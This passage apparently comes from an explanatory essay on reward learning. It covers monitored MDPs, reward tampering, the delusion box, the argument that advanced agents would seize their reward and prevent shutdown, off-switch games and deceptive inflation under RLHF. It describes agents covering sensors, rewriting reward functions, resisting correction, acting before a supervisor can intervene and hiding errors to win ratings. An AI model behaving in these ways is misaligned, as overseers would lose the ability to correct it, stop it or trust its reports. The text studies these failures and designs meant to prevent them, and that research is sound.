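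All these agents were given the same objective, in which hidden rewards count in full, but that wasn't enough to make them pursue it. Under the standard of fit, the first agent's policy is best for a different reward function, one that counts only the rewards the monitor shows. The verdict on the household robot in a given home therefore depends on its learning algorithm as well as its official reward. To apply the dependence standard, a tester could change the penalty for spills while the owner is watching and see whether the robot's behaviour changes when she is out. A robot with a reward model should pass, though its behaviour may change slowly because the model averages the new penalty with many old ones.

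The fifth agent also assumes, without being able to check, that rewards don't depend on the monitor. "A spill loses 5 points" and "a spill loses 5 points if someone is looking" predict the same visible rewards. The agent's designers choose the first when they index the table by the environment's state and leave out the monitor's. The assumption is correct in these tasks because it is part of the definition of a monitored MDP.

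### When a reward model is enough

Parisi and colleagues prove that this kind of agent will eventually learn the best policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite and three conditions hold:

- The agent can get from any combination of environment state and monitor state to any other.
- For every action in every environment state, there is some situation in which the monitor will show the reward.
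- The monitor is *truthful*, which means that it shows either the real reward or nothing.

The proof assumes that the agent never completely stops exploring, but acts more and more often on its best estimates. The first two conditions then ensure that it sees the reward for every environment state and action infinitely many times. The third ensures that the rewards it sees are real, so each average in its table converges to the true expected reward. Using these averages in place of hidden rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, as with Kosoy's perceived effective reward. The usual proof that Q-learning converges then applies.

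The second condition doesn't require the monitor to show a reward in every situation. The robot can learn about spills entirely from evenings when its owner is home. The conditions also aren't strictly necessary. For example, a monitor that altered rewards by potential shaping would be untruthful but wouldn't change the best policy.

Convergence can take much longer when some rewards are hidden. In the simple task, the agent with the reward model needed about 160 steps on average to find the best policy, compared with 97 for an agent that saw everything. When Parisi and colleagues added random noise to the rewards in the button task, the numbers were about 11,300 and 5,600.

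Some monitors discourage the agent from looking at its reward. In another of their tasks, only one of five monitors works at each step. Asking the working monitor shows the agent its reward but carries a penalty of 0.2, while asking any other shows nothing and gives a bonus of 0.001. Until the agent has seen the reward at the goal, it prefers to collect the 0.001 bonuses. With noisy rewards, it took about 56,000 steps on average to find the best policy, and in 3 runs out of 100 it hadn't found it by the end of training.

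A reward model can't fill in missing rewards correctly if the agent hasn't observed the rewards the model needs to learn from. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty, so its best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button. An optimistic agent initially assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. Because it hasn't pushed the button, it sees no reward and has no reason to lower its estimate, so it keeps taking the small coin.

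Their remedy is to separate exploring from estimating value. The agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often. If the logarithm of the number of steps so far, divided by the number of times it has tried that combination, is above a threshold, it goes there even if it expects to do badly. With a threshold of 1, it must have tried every combination about 9 times by step 10,000 but only about 14 times by step 1,000,000. It therefore spends a shrinking share of its time exploring, but it eventually pushes the button.

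### Rewards the monitor never shows

If the owner never enters one of the rooms and no sensor works there, the second condition no longer holds. The robot then cannot learn what its actions in that room are worth, however much it explores.

Parisi and colleagues call two problems *indistinguishable* if, whatever policy the agent follows, they give the same probabilities for everything it could see. They call a problem *solvable* if one policy is best in every problem indistinguishable from it. Otherwise, no algorithm can learn the best policy in all of them, because the agent would see the same things in each and settle on the same policy, which would be wrong in at least one. At the extreme, the monitor never shows anything, and the agent can only maximise the monitor's own rewards.

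In between, the agent can still learn something. Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that does best in the worst of the indistinguishable problems:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m' \in [m]}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t \,\Big|\, \pi, m'\Big]$$

Here $[m]$ is the set of problems that the agent can't distinguish from the real problem $m$, and $r_t$ is the sum of the environment's and the monitor's rewards. In practice, the agent assumes that every reward it can never see is the lowest possible. The resulting *minimax* policy is the same as the ordinary best policy if the agent can eventually see every reward.

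*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the policy with an agent that has three options. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The minimax agent takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

How much reward the minimax agent gives up depends on what else it knows. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. An agent that maximised its expected reward would go left if it was more than about 92% sure of the treasure. At 99%, going left has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. The minimax agent still takes the gold, because it ignores how likely each possible outcome is.

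The bodyguard robot would do badly under this rule. If it had to learn its reward, it would assume that stepping in front of the bullets was worth nothing, because it could never see the reward for doing so. It would stay back and leave the person with a 20% chance of survival. A worst-case rule that protects an agent from unseen disasters also stops it from pursuing unseen benefits, even when there is good evidence for them.

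The agent also has to work out which rewards it can never see. If it is optimistic about these rewards, it will keep trying to see them forever, but if it is pessimistic from the start, it will avoid places whose rewards it could have seen with more effort. *Model-Based Exploration* divides the agent's time between two kinds of episode.

In an *optimise* episode, the agent acts on its best estimates. For a reward it has seen, it uses the average plus a small bonus that shrinks as it sees the reward more often. For a reward it has never seen, it uses the lowest possible value. Seeing the reward once is enough to replace that pessimistic value, even when the monitor later shows nothing, so this method differs from counting every missing reward as −10.

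In an *observe* episode, the agent ignores its ordinary rewards and tries to see something new. It values an action by the highest chance of seeing the reward that is still plausible. If it has tried the action $n$ times and seen nothing, this is:

$$1 - e^{-\beta/n}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. With $\beta = 3$, the value is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. Actions the agent has rarely tried also get a bonus.

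The number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. If the logarithm is to base 2, the agent spends about 10 of its first 1,000 episodes this way. It therefore keeps checking for rewards it has never seen, but less and less often.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee. With as high a probability as we like, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax policy's value on all but a limited number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that number is:

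$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance that the monitor shows a reward. If a monitor shows a reward one time in twenty, the limit is twenty times higher than if it always shows it. The limit is far too high to be useful as a forecast, since $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ alone is ten billion when $\gamma$ is 0.99. But it shows that an agent can learn the minimax policy in finite time, even if the monitor hides some rewards forever. It doesn't cover how far that policy falls short of the true best.

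One test used a grid with a snake, a treasure chest and some cells whose rewards never appear. The algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid those cells, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time. The exploration method from the corridor example kept visiting those cells because it started with random guesses about their rewards and never saw anything to correct them. On 48 other test problems, the new algorithm did better than the older one on 43 and about as well on the remaining 5.

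The hidden cells in that grid did have rewards of −10, so assuming the worst was correct. The test therefore couldn't show how much the agent would lose by making the same assumption where the hidden rewards were good.

### Guessing from similar cases

A person who had seen the owner get upset about water in the kitchen would expect the same reaction to water in the bedroom. The agents described so far can't make this inference, because they keep a separate table entry for every state. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the table with a neural network, which can predict rewards in states it has never seen from their similarity to states it has.

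The agent is a robot that waters eight plants in a room of 100 squares. It gets 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. A table for this task would need more than $10^{21}$ states. When the robot could request to see its rewards for a penalty, a network with a reward model learned a nearly optimal policy and soon stopped making requests. Robots without a reward model did worse, in much the same ways as on the small grid. The one that counted missing rewards as 0 always requested monitoring, and the one that skipped updates when the reward was missing requested it whenever it watered a plant.

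Next, Mohammedalamen and Bowling let the robot see its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is unsolvable by the earlier definition, because nothing the robot sees rules out a reward function under which it shouldn't water plants on the right. A robot that assumed the worst about every unseen reward would stay out of the right half. The robot with the network watered plants about equally well on both sides. Its predictions were also about equally accurate, with an average squared error on the right 1.004 times that on the left.

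So the network succeeded, although success could not be guaranteed, because plants on the right are like plants on the left. The researchers then put four cacti in the right half, with a reward of −1 for watering one. The robot watered them about as often as it watered the plants there, even though they looked different in its input. It had learned that watering dry plants was good, and nothing it saw on the left could have taught it that cacti were an exception. The error on the right was now about two billion times that on the left. The ratio is so large because the network predicted the rewards it could see almost perfectly, and that accuracy did not reveal the mistake.

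The robot with the network waters cacti because it wrongly predicts the hidden reward, not because it counts a missing reward as zero. If someone showed it the penalty for watering a cactus, it could correct its prediction and stop watering cacti on both sides. An evaluator who saw it water a cactus would need to know what it predicted before concluding that it didn't care about the rule.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same visible rewards, each from a different random starting point. The models' predictions tend to be similar in familiar cases and to differ in strange ones. The learning algorithm repeatedly draws ten models at random and improves the policy's reward under the model where it does worst, or its average reward under the worst five. This is a milder form of the minimax rule because it covers only the reward functions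 the models learned, not every possible one.

The researchers tested this in a room where the robot could see the rewards for both plants and cacti on the left, but new kinds of plant grew only on the right. The robot with a single reward model watered one new kind about 4 times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants on the left. They suspect the network treated the new plant as a kind of "super-plant" because the new plant's code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. The average varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.

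The cautious robots watered this new plant only about a fifth as often as the robot with a single model, and watered ordinary plants at least 16% more often. Their caution therefore didn't make them avoid the whole unmonitored half, whereas the strict worst-case rule would have. But they avoided the new plants because their models disagreed about them, and they had no evidence that watering them was harmful. If the new plants had needed water, the cautious robots would have left most of them unwatered.

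## Checking whether feedback is the goal or evidence about it

When the household robot's owner shows it a reward, the robot might want the number to be high, or it might want the floor to be dry and use the number to find out whether it is.

Suppose a sensor reports "dry" or "wet" each time a robot responds to a spill. One robot values a "dry" reading at 1 and a "wet" reading at 0. Another values a dry floor at 1 and a wet floor at 0, whatever the sensor reports. Mopping dries the floor 90% of the time and the sensor is accurate, so both robots expect 0.9 from mopping and 0 from doing nothing. Both will mop, so an observer couldn't tell which robot values the reading and which values the dry floor, however long they watched.

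Suppose both robots discover that putting a dry cloth over the sensor makes it read "dry" without removing the water. The robot that wants a good reading expects 1 from the cloth and 0.9 from mopping, so it uses the cloth. The robot that wants a dry floor expects 0 from the cloth, so it mops. They would also behave differently if the sensor were stuck on "dry". The first robot would have no reason to mop and would give up as much as 0.1 per spill to prevent a repair. The second would keep mopping and might ask for a repair, because it could use a working sensor to tell when to mop again.

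These choices apply the dependence standard, so the tester has to know what the robot expects each option to do. A robot that wanted good readings might leave the cloth alone because it expected its owner to notice and fit a better sensor.

### When the reward is part of the input

Some theoretical agents want the reading by design. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to act in an unknown environment. As Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI keeps every computable hypothesis that fits its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), the environment sends AIXI two things in each cycle $k$: an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$. If AIXI plans up to cycle $m$, it picks the action:

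$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a program that might be running the environment. It must reproduce everything AIXI has received so far and go on to produce the observations and rewards in question. $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program 10 bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI weights each possible total reward by the weights of the programs that would produce it, assuming it will also choose its later actions well.

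A program $q$ might simulate a whole house, with a floor, a sensor and a wire from the sensor to AIXI. But AIXI adds up only the numbers that arrive along the wire.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could control the signals they receive from the environment. They imagined a *delusion box* that sits between the environment and the agent and can replace anything the environment sends. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at every step.

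An agent that maximises its reward signal will set the box to output 1, the highest possible reward, once it is confident enough that it has a box. Call its confidence $P$, and suppose it would average $\bar{r}$ per step if it had a box and didn't use it. If the agent tries to use the box, it expects at least $P$, even if it would get nothing in a world without a box. If it doesn't try, it expects at most $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$, even if a world without a box would always give it 1. Trying must therefore be better when:

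$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

An agent that averages 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67% sure, and one that averages 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure.

Removing the reward signal and letting the agent judge its success from what it observes wouldn't help. Ring and Orseau's "goal-seeking" agent does this, and each step of delay halves the value it places on reaching its goal. Suppose reaching the goal without the box takes 10 steps, but the box can produce the right observations in 4. The agent will use the box by the time $P$ exceeds $2^{4-10}$, or about 1.6%. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs will set the box to output something predictable. Of their four agents, only the one whose goal is to learn as much as possible avoids constant use of the box, because it can't learn about the world from messages it wrote itself.

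Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. Once an agent has fixed its reward at 1, that reward can fall only if the environment changes the code that keeps it there. They argue that, in a simplified case, the agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. It would still watch the world for threats, so an observer might think it cared about the world.

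### Would an advanced agent intervene in its own reward?

The delusion box is an assumption, but Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find something like it. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

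He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, and a computer reads the number from the camera's image and gives it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The *distal* hypothesis is that its reward is the number on the display, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that its reward is the number in the camera's image. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, so it will reject the distal hypothesis.

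From then on, the agent can get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees. If people caught it doing this, for example by holding up a piece of paper, they would turn it off. Cohen therefore thinks the agent would have to prevent anyone from interfering, and would then use whatever energy it could get to make its control a little more secure. In an article republished on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent.

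The argument has six assumptions:

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the distal hypothesis is far more likely than the proximal one.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would give it secure control of its reward.
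6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people, at any game that it is possible to win.

The second, third and fourth assumptions depend on one another. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step by doing what people want and would earn 1 per step if it controlled the camera. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the camera's number is what counts, and testing this would lose it one step's reward. The test then has an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for every later step, so it is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than 400 steps. If the agent gave the proximal hypothesis one chance in a billion, it would have to care about more than four billion steps. (This calculation treats control of the camera as certain and free, which the last two assumptions only partly justify.)

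Cohen accepts that some agents don't meet these assumptions. A chess program fails the third, because a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that scores its games would be much more complicated than one about winning at chess. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards fails the fourth, because even a short experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, though he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that meet it.

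Designers could also try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count, for instance by holding up papers themselves and pressing a button that marks the resulting rewards as mistakes. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt the hypothesis that its reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the earlier one but still fits all the evidence. He thinks it may be worth studying whether designers could add enough complications to make the agent dismiss the proximal hypothesis, but he doesn't claim they could.

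A deeper objection, which Alex Turner argues for in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that reinforcement learning needn't produce an agent that wants reward at all. An interviewer put a version of this to Cohen, arguing that if you breed only the dogs that do a trick best, you get dogs that do the trick, and none of them need ever learn about the breeding. *Reward Function Design* makes the related point that agents that plan usually judge a plan with a *value function* learned from past rewards, not with the real reward function. The two functions may rate a plan differently when it is unlike anything the agent has done before, such as seizing control of a camera.

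Cohen replies that an agent facing a long series of unfamiliar video games can do well in all of them only if it looks for clues about what it should do, such as a score on the screen. Whatever we call those clues, the agent treats them as information about its goal and could interfere with them. He also doubts that an agent could get much more reward than any person without trying to.

This is a good reply for agents that observe a score and use it to choose what to do next, but it doesn't show that such an agent must want the score itself. Alice, the malaria donor in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, also relies on clues about whether she is succeeding. If she discovered that she could make the charity send her false reports of lives saved, she would conclude that reports can be false, not that she had wanted false reports all along. Cohen's agent draws the other conclusion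 from its piece of paper because its only initial goal is to maximise its reward signal, whatever that turns out to depend on. Cohen asks in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid his assumptions.

### Tampering with the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) looks for designs that remove the agent's reason to interfere with its reward. An agent's observed reward usually comes from a program that takes in information and outputs a number. The agent can tamper with the program (*reward function tampering*) or with the program's input (*input tampering*). Rewriting the household sensor's software would be reward function tampering, and covering the sensor with a cloth would be input tampering.

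One method is to draw a diagram of what causes what. An agent has a reason to change something only if there is a causal path from its actions, through that thing, to whatever it is maximising. A design that cuts every such path removes the reason, however capable the agent is. The diagrams can't show that an agent *will* tamper, because a path may exist but have no effect.

One of their examples is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its observed reward at each step is:

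$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The designers want diamonds to count as +1 and rocks as −1, but the program initially rewards rocks instead. A user in the grid will correct this mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip either setting between −1 and +1 by standing on a particular square. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 at each step, while the intended reward is 0.

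One solution is to have the agent judge possible futures by the reward function it has *now*. At step $k$ it maximises:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at step $t$. An agent that currently values rocks gains nothing by making its future self value diamonds as well, so it has no reason to flip the settings to get higher numbers.

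But the agent may now have a reason to *protect* its reward function. If it realises that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, it will avoid the user so that the mistake stays, and it will collect rocks. To prevent this, the designers can make the agent plan as if its present reward function would control all its later actions. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or to seek out the settings, so in the example the user corrects the reward function and the agent collects diamonds. However, the agent won't protect its reward function from accidents either.

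This solution requires the reward function to be *private*, meaning that it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the settings themselves. If the agent does account for future changes to its reward function, that function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might change it to learn something from the user's reaction.

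The other solution is to stop the agent from influencing, on average, what it learns about its goal. This could be done by *direct learning*, in which the agent's reward is given by the intended reward function. The agent doesn't know this function, and anything the user does or says is only evidence about it. The agent can't change the function, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it believes the user is trustworthy, and it ignores a source it thinks is unreliable.

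A *counterfactual* agent works out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then pursues that reward function, whatever happens in reality. Tampering with the settings can't change what would have happened under the fixed policy. This approach requires that the agent has learned how the user behaves, and that this behaviour is regular enough to predict.

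### Tampering with the input

An agent can still fool a reward function without changing it. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward program counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A reward maximiser covers all four squares with fakes and walks to the goal area.

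Everitt and colleagues' simplest solution is to make the reward depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of choices reliably does the task, a designer can write a program that rewards only that sequence. This works in theory, but anyone who could write such a program could usually just program the agent to do the task.

Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical solution in 2012, which is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has just taped a diamond to its lens still remembers that the square was empty. If its beliefs are accurate, taping up more diamonds won't make it believe that there are more diamonds, and so won't raise its reward. This is close to planning with a POMDP's belief state.

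The program that calculates the reward has to read those beliefs correctly, which may be difficult. For example, one network might represent 90% confidence in something as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for one would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. Further training could change how an agent's model of the world represents beliefs, and an agent that anticipates this may resist the training unless it plans as if the model will stay the same. As before, the model also has to be private and the reward function has to stay fixed.

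The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal how the task is going. If they never did, predicting observations would not require the model to track the task, and no reward program could find the relevant belief. This solution therefore works for many unobserved rewards, but undetectable ones would require some other source of knowledge.

Inaccurate beliefs are also a problem, though *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that they cause simpler disasters than tampering does. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

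It also matters whether the agent and the reward program use the same sensor. If they share a camera, an agent that covers the lens with fake diamonds has more trouble seeing where it is going. If the household robot has its own camera and the owner's sensor is used only to score the floor, the robot can cover that sensor without losing any information it needs. Other things being equal, an evaluator should therefore worry more about tampering when the sensors are separate.

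These solutions don't ensure that the reward function is good. An agent with no reason to tamper with a badly chosen reward function may pursue it very effectively.

### Assistance games and the off switch

Direct learning is the basis of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2016. Researchers now often call it an *assistance game*. A person and a robot share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is at the start. The robot learns what it can about the function from what the person does.

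This setup defines the robot's goal as a reward it does not observe. The person may press buttons, give orders or demonstrate how to load the dishwasher, and the robot treats all of it as evidence about that reward. The setup does not establish that any particular robot works this way, but if one does, we can calculate how it should respond to someone who wants to turn it off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also wait for a person who knows whether the action is good or bad, and who will allow it if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot should wait.

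Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). If $U$ is the unknown value of the action, the general rule is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The left side is the value the robot expects if an informed person decides, and the right side is the most it can expect if it decides by itself. Letting an informed person who shares its goal decide can never make things worse on average, as long as asking her has no downside of its own.

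Suppose a robot could hide the evidence she relies on, so that she always allowed the action. A robot that valued her *approval* would hide it, because her chance of approving would rise from 60% to 100%. For the robot in the assistance game, hiding the evidence would lower the expected value from 6 to 2, so it should be willing to give up as much as 4 to keep her informed.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain:

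| Probability that the action is good | Expected value of acting | Expected value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain has no reason to wait, though it has no reason not to if the person never makes mistakes. That changes if she can be wrong. Suppose the action is good with probability $p$ and she makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever kind of action it is. The expected value of waiting is:

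$$10p(1 - \varepsilon) - 10(1 - p)\varepsilon = 10(p - \varepsilon)$$

Acting is worth $20p - 10$, so waiting is better only if $\varepsilon < 1 - p$. The robot should therefore let her decide only if she is less likely to be wrong than it would be by acting. At $p = 0.6$, waiting is better if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. At $p = 0.99$, even a 2% error rate is too high, because acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.7.

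A robot also has more reason to wait for a fallible supervisor when a bad action could do more harm. Suppose a bad action is worth −1,000 instead of −10. For the robot that is 99% sure its action is good, the expected value of acting is then −0.1, while the expected value of waiting for a supervisor who is wrong 2% of the time is about 9.5.

### Three objections to learning the reward from people

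Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the robot's reason to obey depends on its designers having specified its beliefs and possible reward functions correctly. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) Suppose the action is good 60% of the time, but a programming error makes the robot 99% sure that it is good. If its owner is wrong 2% of the time, the robot will ignore her and get an average payoff of 2, when waiting for her decision would have averaged 5.8. The error gives the robot a reason to disregard the off switch when people most need one, which is when the designers have made a mistake.

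Giving the robot a broad prior that rules nothing out would help it learn from its mistakes, but Everitt and colleagues identify a difficulty that more data can't solve. To learn from people, the robot needs a rule that connects what they do with what they want. The designer has to supply this rule, because the robot never observes the intended reward and so can't check the rule against experience. If the designer wrongly assumes that people are roughly rational, more observations may only make the robot more confident of the wrong answer.

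Carey suggests looking for systems that would obey a shutdown command even if only one small, carefully checked part of them worked. As a possible compromise, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the robot could learn the intended reward but plan as if nobody would ever change its learning process. It would then have no reason to resist a change, and if its learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that outputs the reward function currently installed.

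Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a robot will stop deferring once it has learned all it can from people, even if it is still uncertain. He calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Suppose the robot is still only 60% sure that an action is good, but its owner can't judge actions of this kind and decides correctly only half the time. Waiting for her decision is then worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1, while acting is worth 2, so asking her no longer helps, even though the robot is just as uncertain as before.

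One reply is that the robot *should* stop deferring at this point. If its probabilities are right, going ahead produces better results on average by its owner's reward function. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that ignoring an instruction does no harm if the instruction is mistaken. But this reply depends on the robot's probabilities being right, and its owner may want to switch it off because she thinks they are wrong. Yudkowsky's objection therefore shows that a robot can share someone's goal without obeying them, so a designer who needs obedience has to get it in some other way. It doesn't show that the robot lacks the goal its designers gave it.

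Agents that learn their reward may try to learn whichever reward is easiest to get. Armstrong and colleagues examined this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Suppose a robot's owner is equally likely to want it to cook or to clean. Cooking is worth 10 if she wants it to cook, cleaning is worth 4 if she wants it to clean, and doing the wrong task is worth 0. She will tell the robot what she really wants if it asks after lunch, but she will always tell it to cook if it asks when she is hungry.

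A robot that adopts a person's answer as its reward function expects a reward of 10 if it asks when she is hungry and 7 if it asks after lunch. It therefore waits until she is hungry, asks, and cooks. But half the time she actually wants it to clean, so the true average reward is only 5. A robot that treats her answer as evidence knows that hungry people always tell it to cook, so it would learn nothing by asking then. It asks after lunch instead, because it expects 7 from doing so and 5 from asking when she is hungry.

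Armstrong and colleagues call the second robot's learning process *uninfluenceable*. The robot can choose how much to learn about her wishes but, like the agent listening for the tiger, it can't change what it expects to conclude on average.

Everitt and colleagues warn that this doesn't make every way of learning acceptable. A robot that wants better evidence could interrogate its owner by force. If she minds, that counts against the plan under the intended reward function, but only if the robot already has some idea that she minds.

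### When the person sees only part of what happened

In the examples so far, the person knows more about the reward than the robot does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the reverse problem in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where people compare examples of a model's behaviour and a training algorithm turns their preferences into a reward. In their analysis, the model sees the full state of the world, but the people see only part of it and have to guess the rest.

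In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. Suppose the installation fails. If the user sees the error, she rates the result at 0. If the assistant hides the error, she sees a clean log, thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, and rates it at 0.8. Training on her ratings will favour hiding the error, although the result is worth 0 either way. They call this *deceptive inflation*.

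People who can't see everything may also underrate good work. Suppose the installation succeeds. If the log is short, the user rates the result only 0.8, though it is worth 1. A very long log would prove that the installation had worked, but reading it would waste enough of her time to reduce the value to 0.9, which is also how she would rate it. Training would therefore favour the long log even though it leaves her worse off. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that if what people see is determined entirely by the state, any policy that looks best to them but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

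If the designers know exactly how people form beliefs from what they see, they can account for this when they learn the reward function. Lang and colleagues show that this is sometimes enough to recover the true return, up to an additive constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. In other cases, several return functions fit all the feedback people could give, and a policy chosen using the wrong one can be arbitrarily bad.

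A supervisor's limited view also changes the off-switch calculation. Suppose the robot knows that its action is worth +10, but its owner has seen no evidence and thinks the action has only a 40% chance of being good. Given what she knows, its average value is −2, so she would sensibly switch the robot off. The robot expects 10 from acting and 0 from waiting, so it will act before she can stop it. If it could show her what it knows, waiting would also be worth 10, and even a slight doubt about whether it had missed something would give it a reason to let her decide.

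## What training on a reward does to a network that never receives it

During training, a language model's scores go to the training algorithm and never to the model. Some people conclude that the network must be trying to get high scores, because training favours them, while others think it can't be, because it never receives a score. To judge either view, we need to know what the score does.

### One update in numbers

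Take a tiny network that answers a question with A or B. It has one adjustable number for each answer, called a *logit*, and it picks A with probability:

$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

Both logits start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. The training algorithm is REINFORCE, the simplest *policy-gradient* method. Methods of this kind change a network's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. After the network picks an answer $a$ and the grader gives it a reward $r$, the algorithm changes the logits $\theta$ like this:

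$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$ is the direction to move the logits to make the chosen answer more likely. If the network picks A when both answers are equally likely, this gradient is +0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's.

Suppose the network picks A, the reward is 1 and the step size is 0.1. A's logit goes up to 0.05, B's goes down to −0.05, and the probability of A becomes:

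$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.525$$

The next time the network runs, it gets the same question and picks A a little more often. The reward entered the update but not the network's input, and the network doesn't store it. A reward of 2 with a step size of 0.05 would have produced the same logits. In a language model, the algorithm changes billions of parameters instead of two, but it still uses the reward only to compute the update.

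Training algorithms usually subtract a number called a *baseline* from the reward before using it. Suppose A always earns 1 and B always earns 0. The table shows how the first update changes A's logit under three baselines.

| Baseline | Change if the network picks A | Change if it picks B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.025 |
| 0.5 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| 10 | −0.45 | +0.5 | +0.025 |

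With a baseline of 10, the better answer counts as −9, so picking A makes A *less* likely. But picking B makes A more likely by a slightly larger amount, and on average the network learns the same thing. The baseline $b$ cancels out because the probabilities of the answers always add up to 1:

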